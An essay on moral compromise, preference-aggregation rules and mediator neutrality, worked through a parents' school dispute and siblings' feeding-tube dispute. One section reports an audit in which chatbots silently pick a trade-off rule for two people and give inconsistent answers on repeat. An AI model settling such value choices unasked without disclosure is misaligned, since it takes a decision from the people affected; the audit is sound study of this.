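People admire Socrates, Thomas More and Gandhi partly because they refused to compromise. Benjamin's book *Splitting the Difference* explores why many people see compromise as a skill in politics but a weakness in ethics, according to a synopsis by the bookseller Powell's. The legal scholar Menkel-Meadow quotes the philosopher David Luban's blunt objection from 1985 that if you negotiate, "you treat your principles as mere interests". Ruth would recognise this objection, because if she accepts five years of religious schooling instead of twelve, she seems to admit that her duty was always a matter of degree.

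Benjamin thinks that a compromise can preserve integrity. Members of a commission can believe a rule is morally mistaken and still sincerely think the commission should adopt it, because they also value reaching a fair agreement with people who reasonably disagree. Menkel-Meadow quotes the philosopher Martin Golding, who saw in compromise "a degree of moral acknowledgment of the other party". On this view, Ruth can concede some years of schooling out of respect for Daniel as a parent without conceding that he is right about God. Magni (2016) opens with the philosopher Avishai Margalit's remark that "compromises tell us who we are", and likewise looks for a form of compromise that expresses a person's integrity instead of threatening it.

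This defence works better for a commissioner than for a parent. A commissioner can separate a personal conviction from an official role, but Ruth's conviction concerns what she must do as a mother. She may be able to compromise if she thinks her duty is to teach her daughter the faith, which she could do at home and at weekends, but not if she thinks it requires this particular school.

Ana's position is harder still, because her signature would authorise what she believes is a killing, and respect for her brother may not seem to her a good enough reason to sign. She might be able to tell the doctors that she objects but won't fight the decision in court. She then wouldn't have to endorse it, but she would give up her half of a shared decision and might still feel complicit.

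### Rotten compromises

Some agreements are wrong even if they bring peace. Margalit (2006) calls these *rotten compromises*, which nobody should sign "come what may". His main example is the Munich agreement of 29 September 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. In return, Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe, a promise he broke within six months.

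In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) thinks that people may go a long way in giving up justice to secure peace. He reserves the word "rotten" for political agreements that establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. Hardly any family settlement comes close to that, and someone who calls an unwelcome school plan rotten is misusing the idea.

Families should still watch for one feature of the Munich agreement, which the four powers made without Czechoslovakia, the country that lost territory under it. Ruth and Daniel could split the difference exactly by moving their daughter between the two schools every term. Each parent would get half of what they wanted, but she would keep losing her friends. Mark could offer to leave the tube in if Ana gave up her share of their mother's house. Even if both were content with that deal, it would use their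 mother's care to settle an argument about property.

Clear cases like these don't resolve the dispute over the tube. Ana may think it inhuman to let their mother die from lack of food, while Mark may think it inhuman to keep her alive in her present state. Each could sincerely refuse to compromise because they think the other's proposal is cruel, and they would need to agree about what is cruel before they could use Margalit's idea to decide who is right.

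## Rules for combining two people's judgements into one choice

If Ruth and Daniel can't find a plan they both endorse, they could each score the schools and use a formula to choose one. An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns several people's ratings or rankings into one choice. Different rules can give different results from the same ratings, so the choice of rule may determine which school they end up with.

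In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested chatbots on pairs of people who had each rated five options from 0 to 10. The table pairs the ratings from one of these test cases with invented schools. A computer drew the ratings at random, which is why Daniel's are so low.

| School | Daniel | Ruth | Sum | Lower rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the congregation's boarding school | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
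| B: the nearby public school | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C: the congregation's day school | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| D: a public school across town with optional religious lessons | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| E: a private school with no religious ties | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

They can discard three schools without any formula. Both parents prefer C to A and D to E. Daniel likes B and D equally and Ruth prefers D, so they can discard B too, although it is the school he originally wanted. That leaves C and D, and the choice between them depends on which rule the parents use.

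### Adding up the ratings or protecting the unhappier parent

C has the highest sum, 10 against 8 for D. The argument for choosing C is that Ruth gains five points compared with D, while Daniel loses only three. D has the highest minimum, 4 against 1 for C. Researchers who design recommendation software for groups call the rule of choosing the highest minimum "least misery". The argument for it is that nobody should have to live with an outcome they can barely stand when a tolerable one is available.

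Both arguments depend on Daniel's numbers meaning the same as Ruth's. His highest rating is 4, which could mean that every school disappoints him or that he rates strictly. If he rates strictly and his ratings need doubling to match hers, his scores become 8 for D and 2 for C. D then overtakes C on the sum, by 12 to 11, even though his opinion of the schools hasn't changed.

The sum therefore depends on comparing *units*, meaning whether one point is as big a gain for Daniel as for Ruth, while the minimum depends on comparing *levels*, meaning whether Daniel at 4 is as well off as Ruth at 4. If Daniel is habitually gloomy and each of his ratings should be four points higher, C wins on the minimum, because its lower rating is 5 and D's is 4. C stays ahead on the sum after that correction, just as D stays ahead on the minimum if Daniel's ratings are doubled. An adviser who adds the ratings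 makes different assumptions about the two people's minds from one who compares the lowest ratings, and neither can check those assumptions from the ratings alone.

One remedy is to stretch each parent's scale so that their favourite school gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. D then beats C by 12.9 to 12.5 on the sum. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* questions whether it is fair to treat a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food as equal to that of someone who is happy only with caviar. Stretching the scales similarly gives a parent who mildly prefers one school as much influence as a parent who would be heartbroken by the other.

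The parents could instead submit only rankings, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. The rule must accept any combination of rankings, produce a consistent overall ranking, and put one option above another whenever everyone does. It must also compare two options only by how people rank those two, and must not let one person dictate every result. Rules that compare units or levels between people, such as the sum and the minimum, can meet all five.

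### Who can afford no deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a rule that doesn't require comparing one person's ratings with the other's. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what happens to each person if they don't agree. Each person's gain from an option is their rating of it minus their rating of the disagreement point. The rule selects the option with the largest product of the two gains.

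Nash derived the product from conditions that a fair bargain should meet. No other available option may be better for both people than the one chosen. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen must not change the result, and two people in identical positions must gain equally. Doubling Daniel's ratings doubles every product, so the order of the schools stays the same.

Suppose that without an agreement the girl would have no school place, and that both parents rate this at 0. Their gains then equal their ratings, and D wins with a product of 16 against 9 for C. Now suppose she would instead stay on at the congregation's kindergarten, which Daniel rates 0 and Ruth rates 4. D gives Ruth no gain over refusing to agree, so its product falls to 4 × 0 = 0. C gives Daniel a gain of 1 and Ruth a gain of 5, so it wins with 5, even though neither parent has changed their mind about any school. C overtakes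 D once Ruth's rating of having no agreement rises above 2⅓.

If the local authority would give the girl a place at B by default, the disagreement point is 4 for Daniel and 2 for Ruth. No school is better than B for Daniel, so the parents can't both gain, and Nash left such cases out of his theory. Daniel could still accept D without being worse off, but he has no reason of his own to do so.

Economists have applied this rule to couples for decades. *Bargaining Power in Marriage* (Pollak, 2005) defines a spouse's bargaining power as how well off that spouse would be without an agreement. Some models assume that the couple would then divorce, and others that they would stay together but stop cooperating. In *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993), spouses who stop cooperating fall back on traditional gender roles. If schooling is traditionally the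 mother's job, Ruth may be the one who fills in the forms when talks fail. Couples spend money differently depending on which of them controls income from sources other than work, which is evidence that fallback positions matter.

But an adviser needs to know what is fair as well as what couples do. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's requirement that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Rawls was writing about citizens, but the requirement also applies to Ana and her brother Mark. Delay already gives Ana what she wants, and Mark can offer her nothing better. A rule that rewards her for this would settle their mother's care in favour of whichever of them loses less by waiting.

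One reply is that nobody will sign an agreement that leaves them worse off than having none, however fair it is, so advice that ignores the disagreement point (what each person gets if they don't agree) may be useless. That is a reason for an adviser to ask about it, but it doesn't justify giving the stronger party more. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) considered how to judge agreements that end a conflict but are lopsided or compromise the parties' principles, and admitted that he had no solution.

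The parents may also misjudge what would happen if they didn't agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Ruth and Daniel could likewise both turn down D and go to court, each expecting to win. An adviser can tell them, without favouring either, that they can't both be right.

### Can a moral conviction have a number?

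Nash's numbers measure how people choose between gambles. Daniel's rating of 2 for E has meaning in this theory only if he would be equally happy with E for certain or with a coin toss between A, which he rates 0, and D, which he rates 4. The theory also assumes *continuity*: if someone prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good to them as the second.

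An absolute duty violates this assumption. Suppose Ruth ranks C with a free bus first, C without one second and B last, and she believes that B would breach her duty to God. Under continuity, she should accept some tiny chance of B in return for the bus. If she would accept no chance at all, no set of numbers describes her preferences, so her refusal to trade a protected value rules out calculation as well as negotiation.

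Few people are this absolute in practice. Ruth would choose C even though it might close or drop its religious character next year, and she drives her daughter to services despite the risk of a crash. Perhaps her duty should get a very large number rather than an infinite one. But then she and Daniel would disagree about the scale. One that stops at 10 would treat her duty as a strong preference, as Daniel's framework does, while one with no upper limit would let her outweigh him every time.

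The parents' judgements may need different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024) point out that the theory of collective choice usually assumes everyone's ratings can be measured on one type of scale, which is doubtful when combining different dimensions of value. Daniel can say that one school leaves his daughter's future somewhat more open than another, while Ruth may judge only whether a choice keeps or breaks a duty. Converting her answer into scores of 9 and 2 adds information she never gave.

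Grades in words, from "I would be glad" to "I could not live with this", might suit Ruth and Daniel better than numbers. But they help only if both parents mean the same thing by each grade, and Ruth may give the lowest grade to a choice she considers a sin, while Daniel gives it to one that would leave him with lasting regret.

People can also misreport their ratings. If Ruth rates B, D and E at 0, C wins on the minimum, because every other school now has a 0 from one of the parents. A rule meant to protect the unhappier parent therefore rewards a parent for exaggerating objections. Daniel can likewise manipulate the sum by raising his rating of D from 4 to 10. A theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that this problem is general. If a rule accepts all rankings, always names one winner, can produce at least three different winners and gives nobody dictatorial power, then in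 some situation someone can get a better result by lying.

Lying successfully takes detailed knowledge of the other people's preferences, but spouses often have it. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) give recruitment and funding as examples of decisions where people hide or distort what they want, and say that people resist software support less for choices such as restaurants. When parents who disagree about God choose a school, their decision is probably more like recruitment than like picking a restaurant.

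### Vetoes, turns and lots

Ruth and Daniel could take turns striking schools off the list until one is left. With five schools, each parent has two strikes. Daniel removes A and C, Ruth removes B and E, and D remains. Nobody has to compare one parent's feelings with the other's. But the result depends on which schools are on the list. If Ruth adds two more day schools run by her congregation, each parent has three strikes. Daniel now dislikes four schools (A, C and the two additions) but can remove only three. Ruth can remove B, D and E, so the remaining school will be one her congregation runs.

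An unlimited veto is simpler and riskier. Ruth may reject everything outside her congregation and Daniel everything inside it. They would then have no agreement, which favors whichever of them minds that less. Ana could use a veto to keep the tube in for as long as their mother lives.

Taking turns works well for frequent choices. Pollak thinks models of repeated bargaining are plausible for everyday decisions, such as what to have for dinner or which television programme to watch, but not for big decisions that change who has power later. Suppose Ruth chooses the school and Daniel gets the next major decision. Once the girl has settled at C, Ruth is in a stronger position if they argue about moving her, while Daniel has only a promise that the next decision will be his. Pollak reports a related result about couples deciding where to live. If they can't make binding promises not to exploit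 an advantage later, they may choose a place that is worse for both of them, or even separate when staying together would have been better.

Drawing lots gives both parents a chance when they can't divide the thing in dispute, and Nash thought a fair bargain might be an agreement to do so. If Ruth and Daniel can draw lots, and their ratings really measure their attitudes to gambles, his product is highest for a draw rather than for D outright. If both rate no agreement at 0, the best draw gives D about a 73% chance and C a 27% chance. If the fallback is the kindergarten, C's chance rises to two in three. An ordinary coin toss avoids these calculations, though Ruth may still object to gambling with a duty.

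The better objection to lots is that the decision is about someone who isn't in the draw. A coin toss is fair between two people with equal claims to a prize, but neither the girl nor Ana and Mark's mother is a prize. Both siblings think there are reasons, to do with their mother's life or her suffering, that make one answer right, and the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on those reasons. A toss may still be better than years of litigation over a school, but it is much harder to defend when the decision is about someone's death.

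### Separate spheres and Sen's paradox

Parents can also divide authority, so that each decides some matters alone. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a minimal division of this kind can conflict with what both people want. His example was about which of two people, if either, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise between parents. Ruth's congregation has one place left on a weekend retreat, and she and Daniel each have the right to decide whether to go. Ruth would most like Daniel to go, because he might learn something, but she would rather go herself than waste the place. Daniel would most like nobody to go, but he would rather go himself than have Ruth come home more certain than ever. If each parent exercises that right, Ruth goes, although both would prefer that Daniel went instead.

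| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Daniel goes | Nobody goes |
| Middle | Ruth goes | Daniel goes |
| Worst | Nobody goes | Ruth goes |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. "Ruth goes" and "nobody goes" differ only in what Ruth does, so her preference decides between them. "Ruth goes" is better than "nobody goes".
2. "Daniel goes" and "nobody goes" differ only in what Daniel does, so his preference decides. "Nobody goes" is better than "Daniel goes".
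3. Both parents prefer "Daniel goes" to "Ruth goes", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must rank it higher.

The ranking now runs in a circle. "Daniel goes" beats "Ruth goes", which beats "nobody goes", which beats "Daniel goes". Every outcome loses to another, so the rule cannot pick a best one. Sen's theorem is that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes, and always avoid such circles.

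Some critics reply that the paradox depends on "meddlesome" preferences and would disappear if Ruth and Daniel each cared only about their own weekend. This is little help here, because people with incompatible moral frameworks often care what the other does. Other critics argue that Sen misdescribed rights, and that Ruth's right lets her choose what to do but doesn't determine how anybody should rank the outcomes. If she goes and Daniel stays at home, nobody has violated any right, although both would have preferred Daniel to go instead. They could agree that he will take her place, but she would have to trust him, because once she has given it up he would rather stay at home.

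According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can return even when a theory lets each person describe and understand the same events in their own way. A theory that allowed for the two parents' different views of the retreat would therefore not necessarily remove their conflict.

Spheres of authority have a more basic limit in the school case, because the girl can attend only one school. If Ruth took charge of education and Daniel of health, Ruth alone would choose the school. Similarly, if Mark took charge of their mother's pain relief and Ana of her feeding, Ana alone would decide about feeding, which is the question that divides them.

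### What chatbots do when nobody names a rule

Du's August 2026 audit tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 2,000 sets of ratings. Half were random numbers like Ruth and Daniel's, and half were real ratings from pairs of people who had seen the same five films. In 1,200 of the sets, choosing by the highest sum gave a different option from choosing by the highest minimum.

Each model received every set under three conditions. In the first, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorised the model to pick a reasonable approach and explain it briefly.

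When the user simply asked, the models nearly always committed to one option. The table shows how often they committed in the cases where the rule mattered, then the share of committed answers that matched the highest sum. The last column shows how often a model changed its choice when Du repeated an identical prompt in a separate test on 250 of the random sets.

| Model | Committed to one option | Highest sum, random ratings | Highest sum, film ratings | Changed on repeat |
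|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

Nearly all the other answers matched the highest-minimum rule. A couple in Ruth and Daniel's position would have had a good chance of getting C from one company's model and D from another's, with no sign that combining their ratings differently would have changed the answer. All three models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use, so the differences don't come from bad arithmetic.

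When the user kept the choice of rule, the models almost entirely stopped committing to an option. GPT-5.6 Sol did so once in 1,200 cases, and the other two never did. Instead, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. Under the same instruction, they usually did make a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so they were not simply refusing to help. GPT-5.6 Sol made one in every such case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%. The models differed more when the two people had different favourites but the sum and the minimum led to the same option, with Claude Sonnet 5 committing in 65% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1%.

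When the user left the choice to the model, every model picked an option every time, but the models disagreed about which one. On the random ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest sum 79% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 53% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 81%. Given the ratings in Ruth and Daniel's table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, to maximise the combined preference, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D, to maximise the lower of the two ratings.

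The user had more or less told the models not to commit, so the near-zero rate shows little more than that they follow such an instruction, which most couples won't know to give. The design also leaves out much of what makes family decisions hard. Du used single exchanges with numerical ratings, and treated one person's numbers as comparable with the other's. Nobody's conscience was involved, and the people who rated the films weren't choosing one together. Matching the highest sum doesn't prove that a model added the ratings, and the models' behaviour may change with the next version.

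Another limit, which matters especially to couples, is that only the user chooses which approach to take. Du's example labels the two sets of ratings "you" and "other". If Daniel is typing, he can see that the minimum gives him D before he chooses, and Ruth may never learn that there was a choice of approach.

### Whether an adviser should choose the rule

The best argument for letting the adviser choose the rule is that the parents can't choose neutrally once they have rated the schools. Ruth will see that the sum gives her C, and Daniel will see that the minimum gives him D, so in debating the rule they would again be arguing about the school. They would need another rule to decide which rule to use. An adviser with no child at the school could break the deadlock. Lubos and colleagues note that no general guide specifies which rule suits which situation, and they suggest that language models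 could propose a rule after studying the group and the decision.

An explicit rule also lets Daniel check the calculation, which is harder when an AI works out a settlement in conversation. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) argues for voting rules in systems where several AI agents represent different people, because negotiation between agents is opaque and can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues best. Even the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground, uses a vote to choose between drafts. But a transparent rule can still favour some outcomes over others. *Fair Agents* also cites a comparison in which AI mediation could favour marginalised groups, while formal aggregation tended to raise overall benefit.

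The objection is that an adviser who picks the rule in this case also picks a school of moral thought. The sum rule reflects the utilitarian idea that total benefit is what counts, and the minimum rule resembles Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off. Ruth may accept neither as an account of what she owes God. If the adviser says only that it has "balanced both preferences", it has taken a side without saying so. Explaining the choice openly would help, but Du's results suggest that the same model might have made and explained the opposite choice on another run.

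Parents could reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule before either rates the options. They might still guess which rule will help them, particularly after months of arguing, but they would have to defend it without knowing the totals. An adviser who comes in later can still show both parents that A, B and E are ruled out, that C depends on counting Ruth's points at the same value as Daniel's, and that the kindergarten place strengthens Ruth's bargaining position, and then ask them to make the remaining choice together.

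If both parents still ask the adviser to choose, it has their permission and isn't taking the decision away from them, but its choice is just as arbitrary. If they only want to break the tie, a coin toss would be more transparent, because both would know the odds.

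## How family mediators handle clashes of values

Family mediators manage a conversation in which the parties work out their own settlement, rather than scoring options or applying a formula. They also promise not to take sides. Researchers have recorded some of these conversations, so we can compare that promise with what mediators do.

### From intake to written agreement

*Mediating Value Conflicts* (Illes, Ellemers and Harinck, 2014) divides mediation into four phases: intake, exploration, negotiation and documenting the agreement. At intake, the mediator explains the process, checks that both people are taking part willingly and asks about violence or intimidation. Some mediators see each person alone first, which was normal at the British service studied in *Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989).

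In the exploration phase, each parent describes the dispute while the mediator listens, asks questions and summarises. The mediator then turns the two accounts into a list of issues. Ruth and Daniel's list would include the choice of school and perhaps who drives, what Ruth teaches at home and what Daniel says about religion in front of the girl. The wording matters because a mediator who wrote "how to protect her from indoctrination" would concede Daniel's case before anyone had argued it, whereas both parents could accept "where she goes to school and how she learns about religion".

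Next, the parents suggest options, ideally several before they criticise any. They compare each option with what both have said they care about and with practical limits such as fees and travel. If tempers rise, or one parent seems to be holding something back, the mediator may call a caucus and speak to each parent privately, after agreeing what may be passed on to the other.

Finally, the mediator writes down what the parents have settled, in terms specific enough to follow, such as the name of the school, who drives on which days and when they will review the plan. Some couples settle everything except the issue that brought them to mediation. Whether the document binds them depends on the country and often on a lawyer or court.

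### What the professional codes require

The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, begin with *self-determination*, the principle that the parties decide the outcome. Each party must make free and informed choices about both the process and the result, and a mediator may not undermine this to raise the settlement rate. The standards define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice, and a mediator who can't remain impartial must withdraw.

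The code of the Family Mediation Council, which covers England and Wales, also requires mediators to stay neutral about the outcome. A mediator may not steer people towards the settlement the mediator prefers, even by predicting what a court would do. But if both people consent, the mediator may tell them that a court would probably not approve a plan.

These rules protect Ruth and Daniel from a mediator who likes one of them better. They protect them less well from one who likes both equally but assumes that a school exists to make children happy and independent. That mediator would start from Daniel's side of the argument but still pass most tests for favouritism.

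The codes also conflict with the duty many mediators feel to protect people who are absent or weak. Greatbatch and Dingwall cite the American mediator John Haynes, who championed the parties' control but thought a mediator might have to "act forcibly" to stop them victimising a child. The British mediator Marian Roberts distinguished impartiality in running the process from neutrality about its result, but she too thought mediators should identify patently unjust settlements and advise the weaker party to reject them. The duty to protect children is hard to apply when the parents disagree about what is good for their child. Ruth, for example, thinks a secular school would harm her daughter, while Daniel thinks a strictly religious one would.

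### Styles of mediation

A *facilitative* mediator runs the process but gives no opinion on the outcome. An *evaluative* mediator assesses each side's case, much as a judge does at a settlement conference, and may predict how a court would rule. *Transformative* mediation, which Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994), aims mainly to help each person see their own choices more clearly and recognise the other's point of view, rather than to reach a settlement.

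A facilitative mediator might ask Ruth and Daniel what each would need to accept the other's choice of school. An evaluative mediator might tell them how local judges have decided similar cases, which brings in whatever standard those judges use. A transformative mediator might let them spend two sessions discussing what faith means to Ruth, and count that as progress even if they still hadn't agreed on a school for the girl. Many mediators mix these styles.

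*Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation* (Waldman, 1997) classifies mediators by how they treat society's norms. In *norm-generating* mediation, the parties supply the norms that will guide their agreement. In *norm-educating* mediation, the mediator tells them which social norms are relevant to their dispute but doesn't urge them to adopt any. In *norm-advocating* mediation, the mediator also argues for including those norms in the agreement.

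Two neighbours arguing over loud music can often generate their own norm, since they probably share some idea of when a reasonable neighbour turns it down. Ana and Mark share less, and a norm-generating mediator who asked them what they owe their mother would hear two incompatible answers. A norm-educating mediator could explain the law on withdrawing tube feeding and how hospitals weigh what a patient would have wanted. A norm-advocating mediator would insist that any agreement respect those rules.

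A mediator who insists on a norm that Ana rejects takes sides, but does so openly, and some disputes require this because the law limits what the siblings can agree to. Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* argues that mediators who ignore norms help the critics who accuse them of having no interest in justice. It quotes Hazel Genn, a civil justice scholar, as saying that mediation "is just about settlement". The opposite danger is that a mediator presents personal convictions as society's norms. In the school dispute, a mediator might say that "most parents today want children to choose for themselves". Even if that is true, it gives Ruth no reason to think she is wrong.

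### How a neutral mediator steers

Mediators' accounts of their own work are poor evidence of how neutral they are, because people naturally describe themselves as competent. Recordings of sessions are better evidence, but *Family mediation* (2010), a research review, found that there were still relatively few robust studies of what happens during sessions.

Greatbatch and Dingwall had tapes of 45 sessions, covering 15 cases and three mediators. They analysed about thirteen minutes of one session line by line. The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two children under five and had agreed on custody, visits and maintenance, but were stuck on property. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with the children. Paul, who was living at his sister's, wanted to sell both the family home and a second house the couple rented out, so that each of them could buy somewhere new.

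As soon as the mediator learned about the second house, she asked whether Paul could live in it. He said it had tenants. She asked whether they could be made to leave, and then whether he was sure he couldn't get the house back if he needed to live there, until he agreed that eviction was possible. Then she asked whether one house each would be an equal division. When Paul objected that the family home was worth much more, she wondered whether Hazel deserved a larger share because her father had paid off the mortgage. Hazel declined to use that argument.

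The mediator never asked how selling both houses might work. When Paul raised his worries about the cost of keeping the family home again, she said, "you're not proposing to take their home away", meaning the children's. It would have been hard for him to say that he was. She offered to send the couple a summary and ended the session without suggesting another.

Greatbatch and Dingwall call this *selective facilitation*. The mediator creates repeated opportunities to discuss one outcome and few or none to discuss its rival, so she doesn't have to argue for the one she favours. Each question about the second house dealt with an obstacle to Paul's living there, and the plan gradually came to look workable. The obstacles to a sale remained because nobody worked on them.

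Paul would have found this hard to challenge. Nearly everything the mediator said was a question, a possibility or a summary of someone else's position, so she could have replied that she was only exploring the options. Greatbatch and Dingwall call such a mediator *formally* neutral, because she never declares a preference, but not *substantively* neutral, because she consistently pursues one result. Every mediator has to decide when to change the subject and whose turn it is to speak. These decisions become selective facilitation when the mediator uses them to influence the outcome.

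They were concerned that clients can't accept or refuse pressure they don't notice, and that nobody can hold a mediator accountable for a goal she hasn't disclosed. They didn't think pressing for a particular result is always wrong, or claim that Paul would have sold the houses if this mediator had explored his plan. They also didn't accuse her of acting unethically. She was helping the person most observers would consider the weaker party, and perhaps the children as well.

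The published analysis covers one case from the 1980s, at a service whose mediators were all trained social workers, so it doesn't show how common steering is today. But the two researchers found that mediators in their sample regularly favoured some outcomes over others. In another recorded session, a mediator went further and talked one party out of offering terms that the other would have accepted.

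The same thing could easily happen in the school dispute. A mediator could ask Ruth whether the girl might attend religious classes on Sundays if she went to the public school, whether the congregation runs a summer camp, and whether Daniel would help with the driving. These questions are considerate, but they all address problems with the public school. If the mediator never asks Daniel what would make the congregation's school bearable, Daniel gains a large advantage without arguing for it. Anyone with a transcript can check for this by counting the questions about how to make each option work. A low count for one option is a good reason to ask the mediator for an explanation, though it doesn't prove bias, since that option may have had fewer problems to solve.

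### Why it matters who speaks first

Mediators can also favour someone without preferring any outcome. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) interviewed 15 mediators and recorded more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts. They argued that neutrality depends on how a mediator manages the parties' stories as well as on the mediator's attitude.

Suppose Ruth speaks first. She says that she and Daniel agreed before the wedding to raise their children in the faith, and that she has kept her side of the agreement while he is now breaking his. She has made the quarrel about a broken promise, and cast herself as the faithful parent and Daniel as the unreliable one. Daniel can reply that he never agreed to a religious school. But even if everyone believes him, he has used his turn to answer her charge and hasn't begun his own account, which is that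 their daughter should be free to choose her beliefs. If he had spoken first, Ruth might have used her turn to deny that she wants to control their daughter.

Cobb and Rifkin found that in 24 of 30 mediation cases, the second person to speak simply denied or refuted the first person's story. They inferred that in many sessions one party never establishes a legitimate position. Giving each person ten uninterrupted minutes doesn't solve this, because the second speaker may use all ten to dispute the first speaker's account.

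The count shows that second speakers usually respond with a denial, but it doesn't show that they would have done better by going first. Someone who has brought a complaint against a neighbour may well speak first, and the neighbour would have to answer the accusation whoever spoke first. The cases also came from community programmes, which handle many disputes besides those between parents. Still, the problem is easy to guard against. The mediator can ask the second parent "What do you want for your daughter?" instead of "How do you respond to that?" An adviser can also collect both accounts before either parent has seen the other's.

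A mediator's vocabulary can weaken moral claims too. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb re-examined 30 of the recorded sessions to see what happened to stories about violence. In 80% of the sessions where such stories came up, the conversation moved from the language of *rights* (who had wronged whom) to the language of *needs* (what each person required from now on). Cobb concluded that mediation helps erase any morality that competes with its own.

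That conclusion rests on one scholar's interpretation of transcripts about a far graver subject than schools. But translating rights into needs is a familiar practice, and it can distort Ruth's claim, as chatbots' tendency to favour autonomy and well-being may. Ruth says that God requires something of her, and the mediator replies, "So you need to feel that your faith is respected." Daniel could respect her faith and still send the girl to the public school. The mediator would also distort Daniel's claim by turning the girl's right to an open future into his "need for reassurance". Mediators summarise all the time, so they should check whether each summary has kept the claim or turned it into a feeling.

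A mediator who tries to correct an imbalance can look biased. *Disputing neutrality* examines a videotaped hearing at a city-run mediation centre in the American Midwest, where one party accused an experienced mediator of taking sides. The mediator said this had never happened to her before. Possible triggers included how she had tried to empower a party, invited the disputants' stories and represented what they had said, all ordinary parts of the job. If Daniel speaks fluently and Ruth struggles, a mediator who helps Ruth put her case may be restoring the balance, but to Daniel she seems to be on his wife's side.

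Rifkin, Cobb and a colleague traced this difficulty to the idea of neutrality. They thought it combines impartiality, which means favouring nobody, with *equidistance*, which means supporting each side equally. Supporting someone involves siding with them for a while, so the two demands conflict. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputed that neutrality includes equidistance. Dropping equidistance removes the conflict, but Ruth may still need help to state her case. It seems better for the mediator to say openly, "I'm going to spend a few minutes making sure I've understood Ruth, and then I'll do the same with you."

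Some scholars respond to this evidence by defending neutrality more firmly. A paper published by AFCC, an association of family court professionals, argues that if the mediator is neutral, mediation can be an important form of justice and can advance people's dignity and freedom without violence. Neutrality can be worth pursuing even if mediators often fall short of it, so the recordings don't refute this argument. But they do give Ruth and Daniel a reason to want more than a mediator's assurance of neutrality.

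### What mediators do when values clash

Illes and colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators, with 18 months to 26 years of experience, about value conflicts they had handled. Many of the disputes were between divorced parents, neighbours or coworkers. The mediators named 66 techniques. Fourteen mentioned listening, summarising and asking follow-up questions, nine listed the parties' concerns or interests, and six used a caucus (a private meeting with one party).

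The mediators didn't agree on what works. Together they named 15 techniques that might make a value conflict worse, but others in the group used nine of them. Eleven chose their methods by analysing the conflict, seven by what suited their own personality, and four by intuition (some gave more than one reason). A couple with a moral dispute may therefore get quite different treatment depending on which mediator is available.

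However, some of the warnings form a pattern. Several were about methods that leave no room for values, such as formal procedures, ordinary bargaining and rushing to a solution, and others were about methods that dwell on values too much. One mediator thought a transformative approach would have led the parties to explore their values so deeply that they clung to them more tightly. Illes and colleagues concluded that mediators should "address but not over-address" the values at stake. A mediator following this advice would let Ruth explain her duty in her own words and hear Daniel state it back correctly, then move on to what each of them will do on a Saturday morning.

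The interviews also suggested that mediators should calm these disputes rather than stir them up. In some quarrels, a mediator can exaggerate how hopeless things are so that the parties protest that it isn't that bad. Three mediators listed this as a technique for value conflicts, but two of those interviewed said it wouldn't have suited the dispute they were describing, and one of these two thought the dispute was exaggerated enough already. One mediator lost patience and got angry, against professional guidance, and found that it worked very well, but nobody should base a method on that one case.

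Outside experts had mixed success. An accountant helped in one family dispute, and a child psychologist in another. But when a lawyer who was also a preacher offered to intervene among members of a strict religious group, they told him that Jesus was already their lawyer. Ruth might accept a psychologist's opinion on how well six-year-olds cope with changing schools, but she wouldn't accept one on whether God's command binds her. The mediator shouldn't ask a psychologist for an opinion on that.

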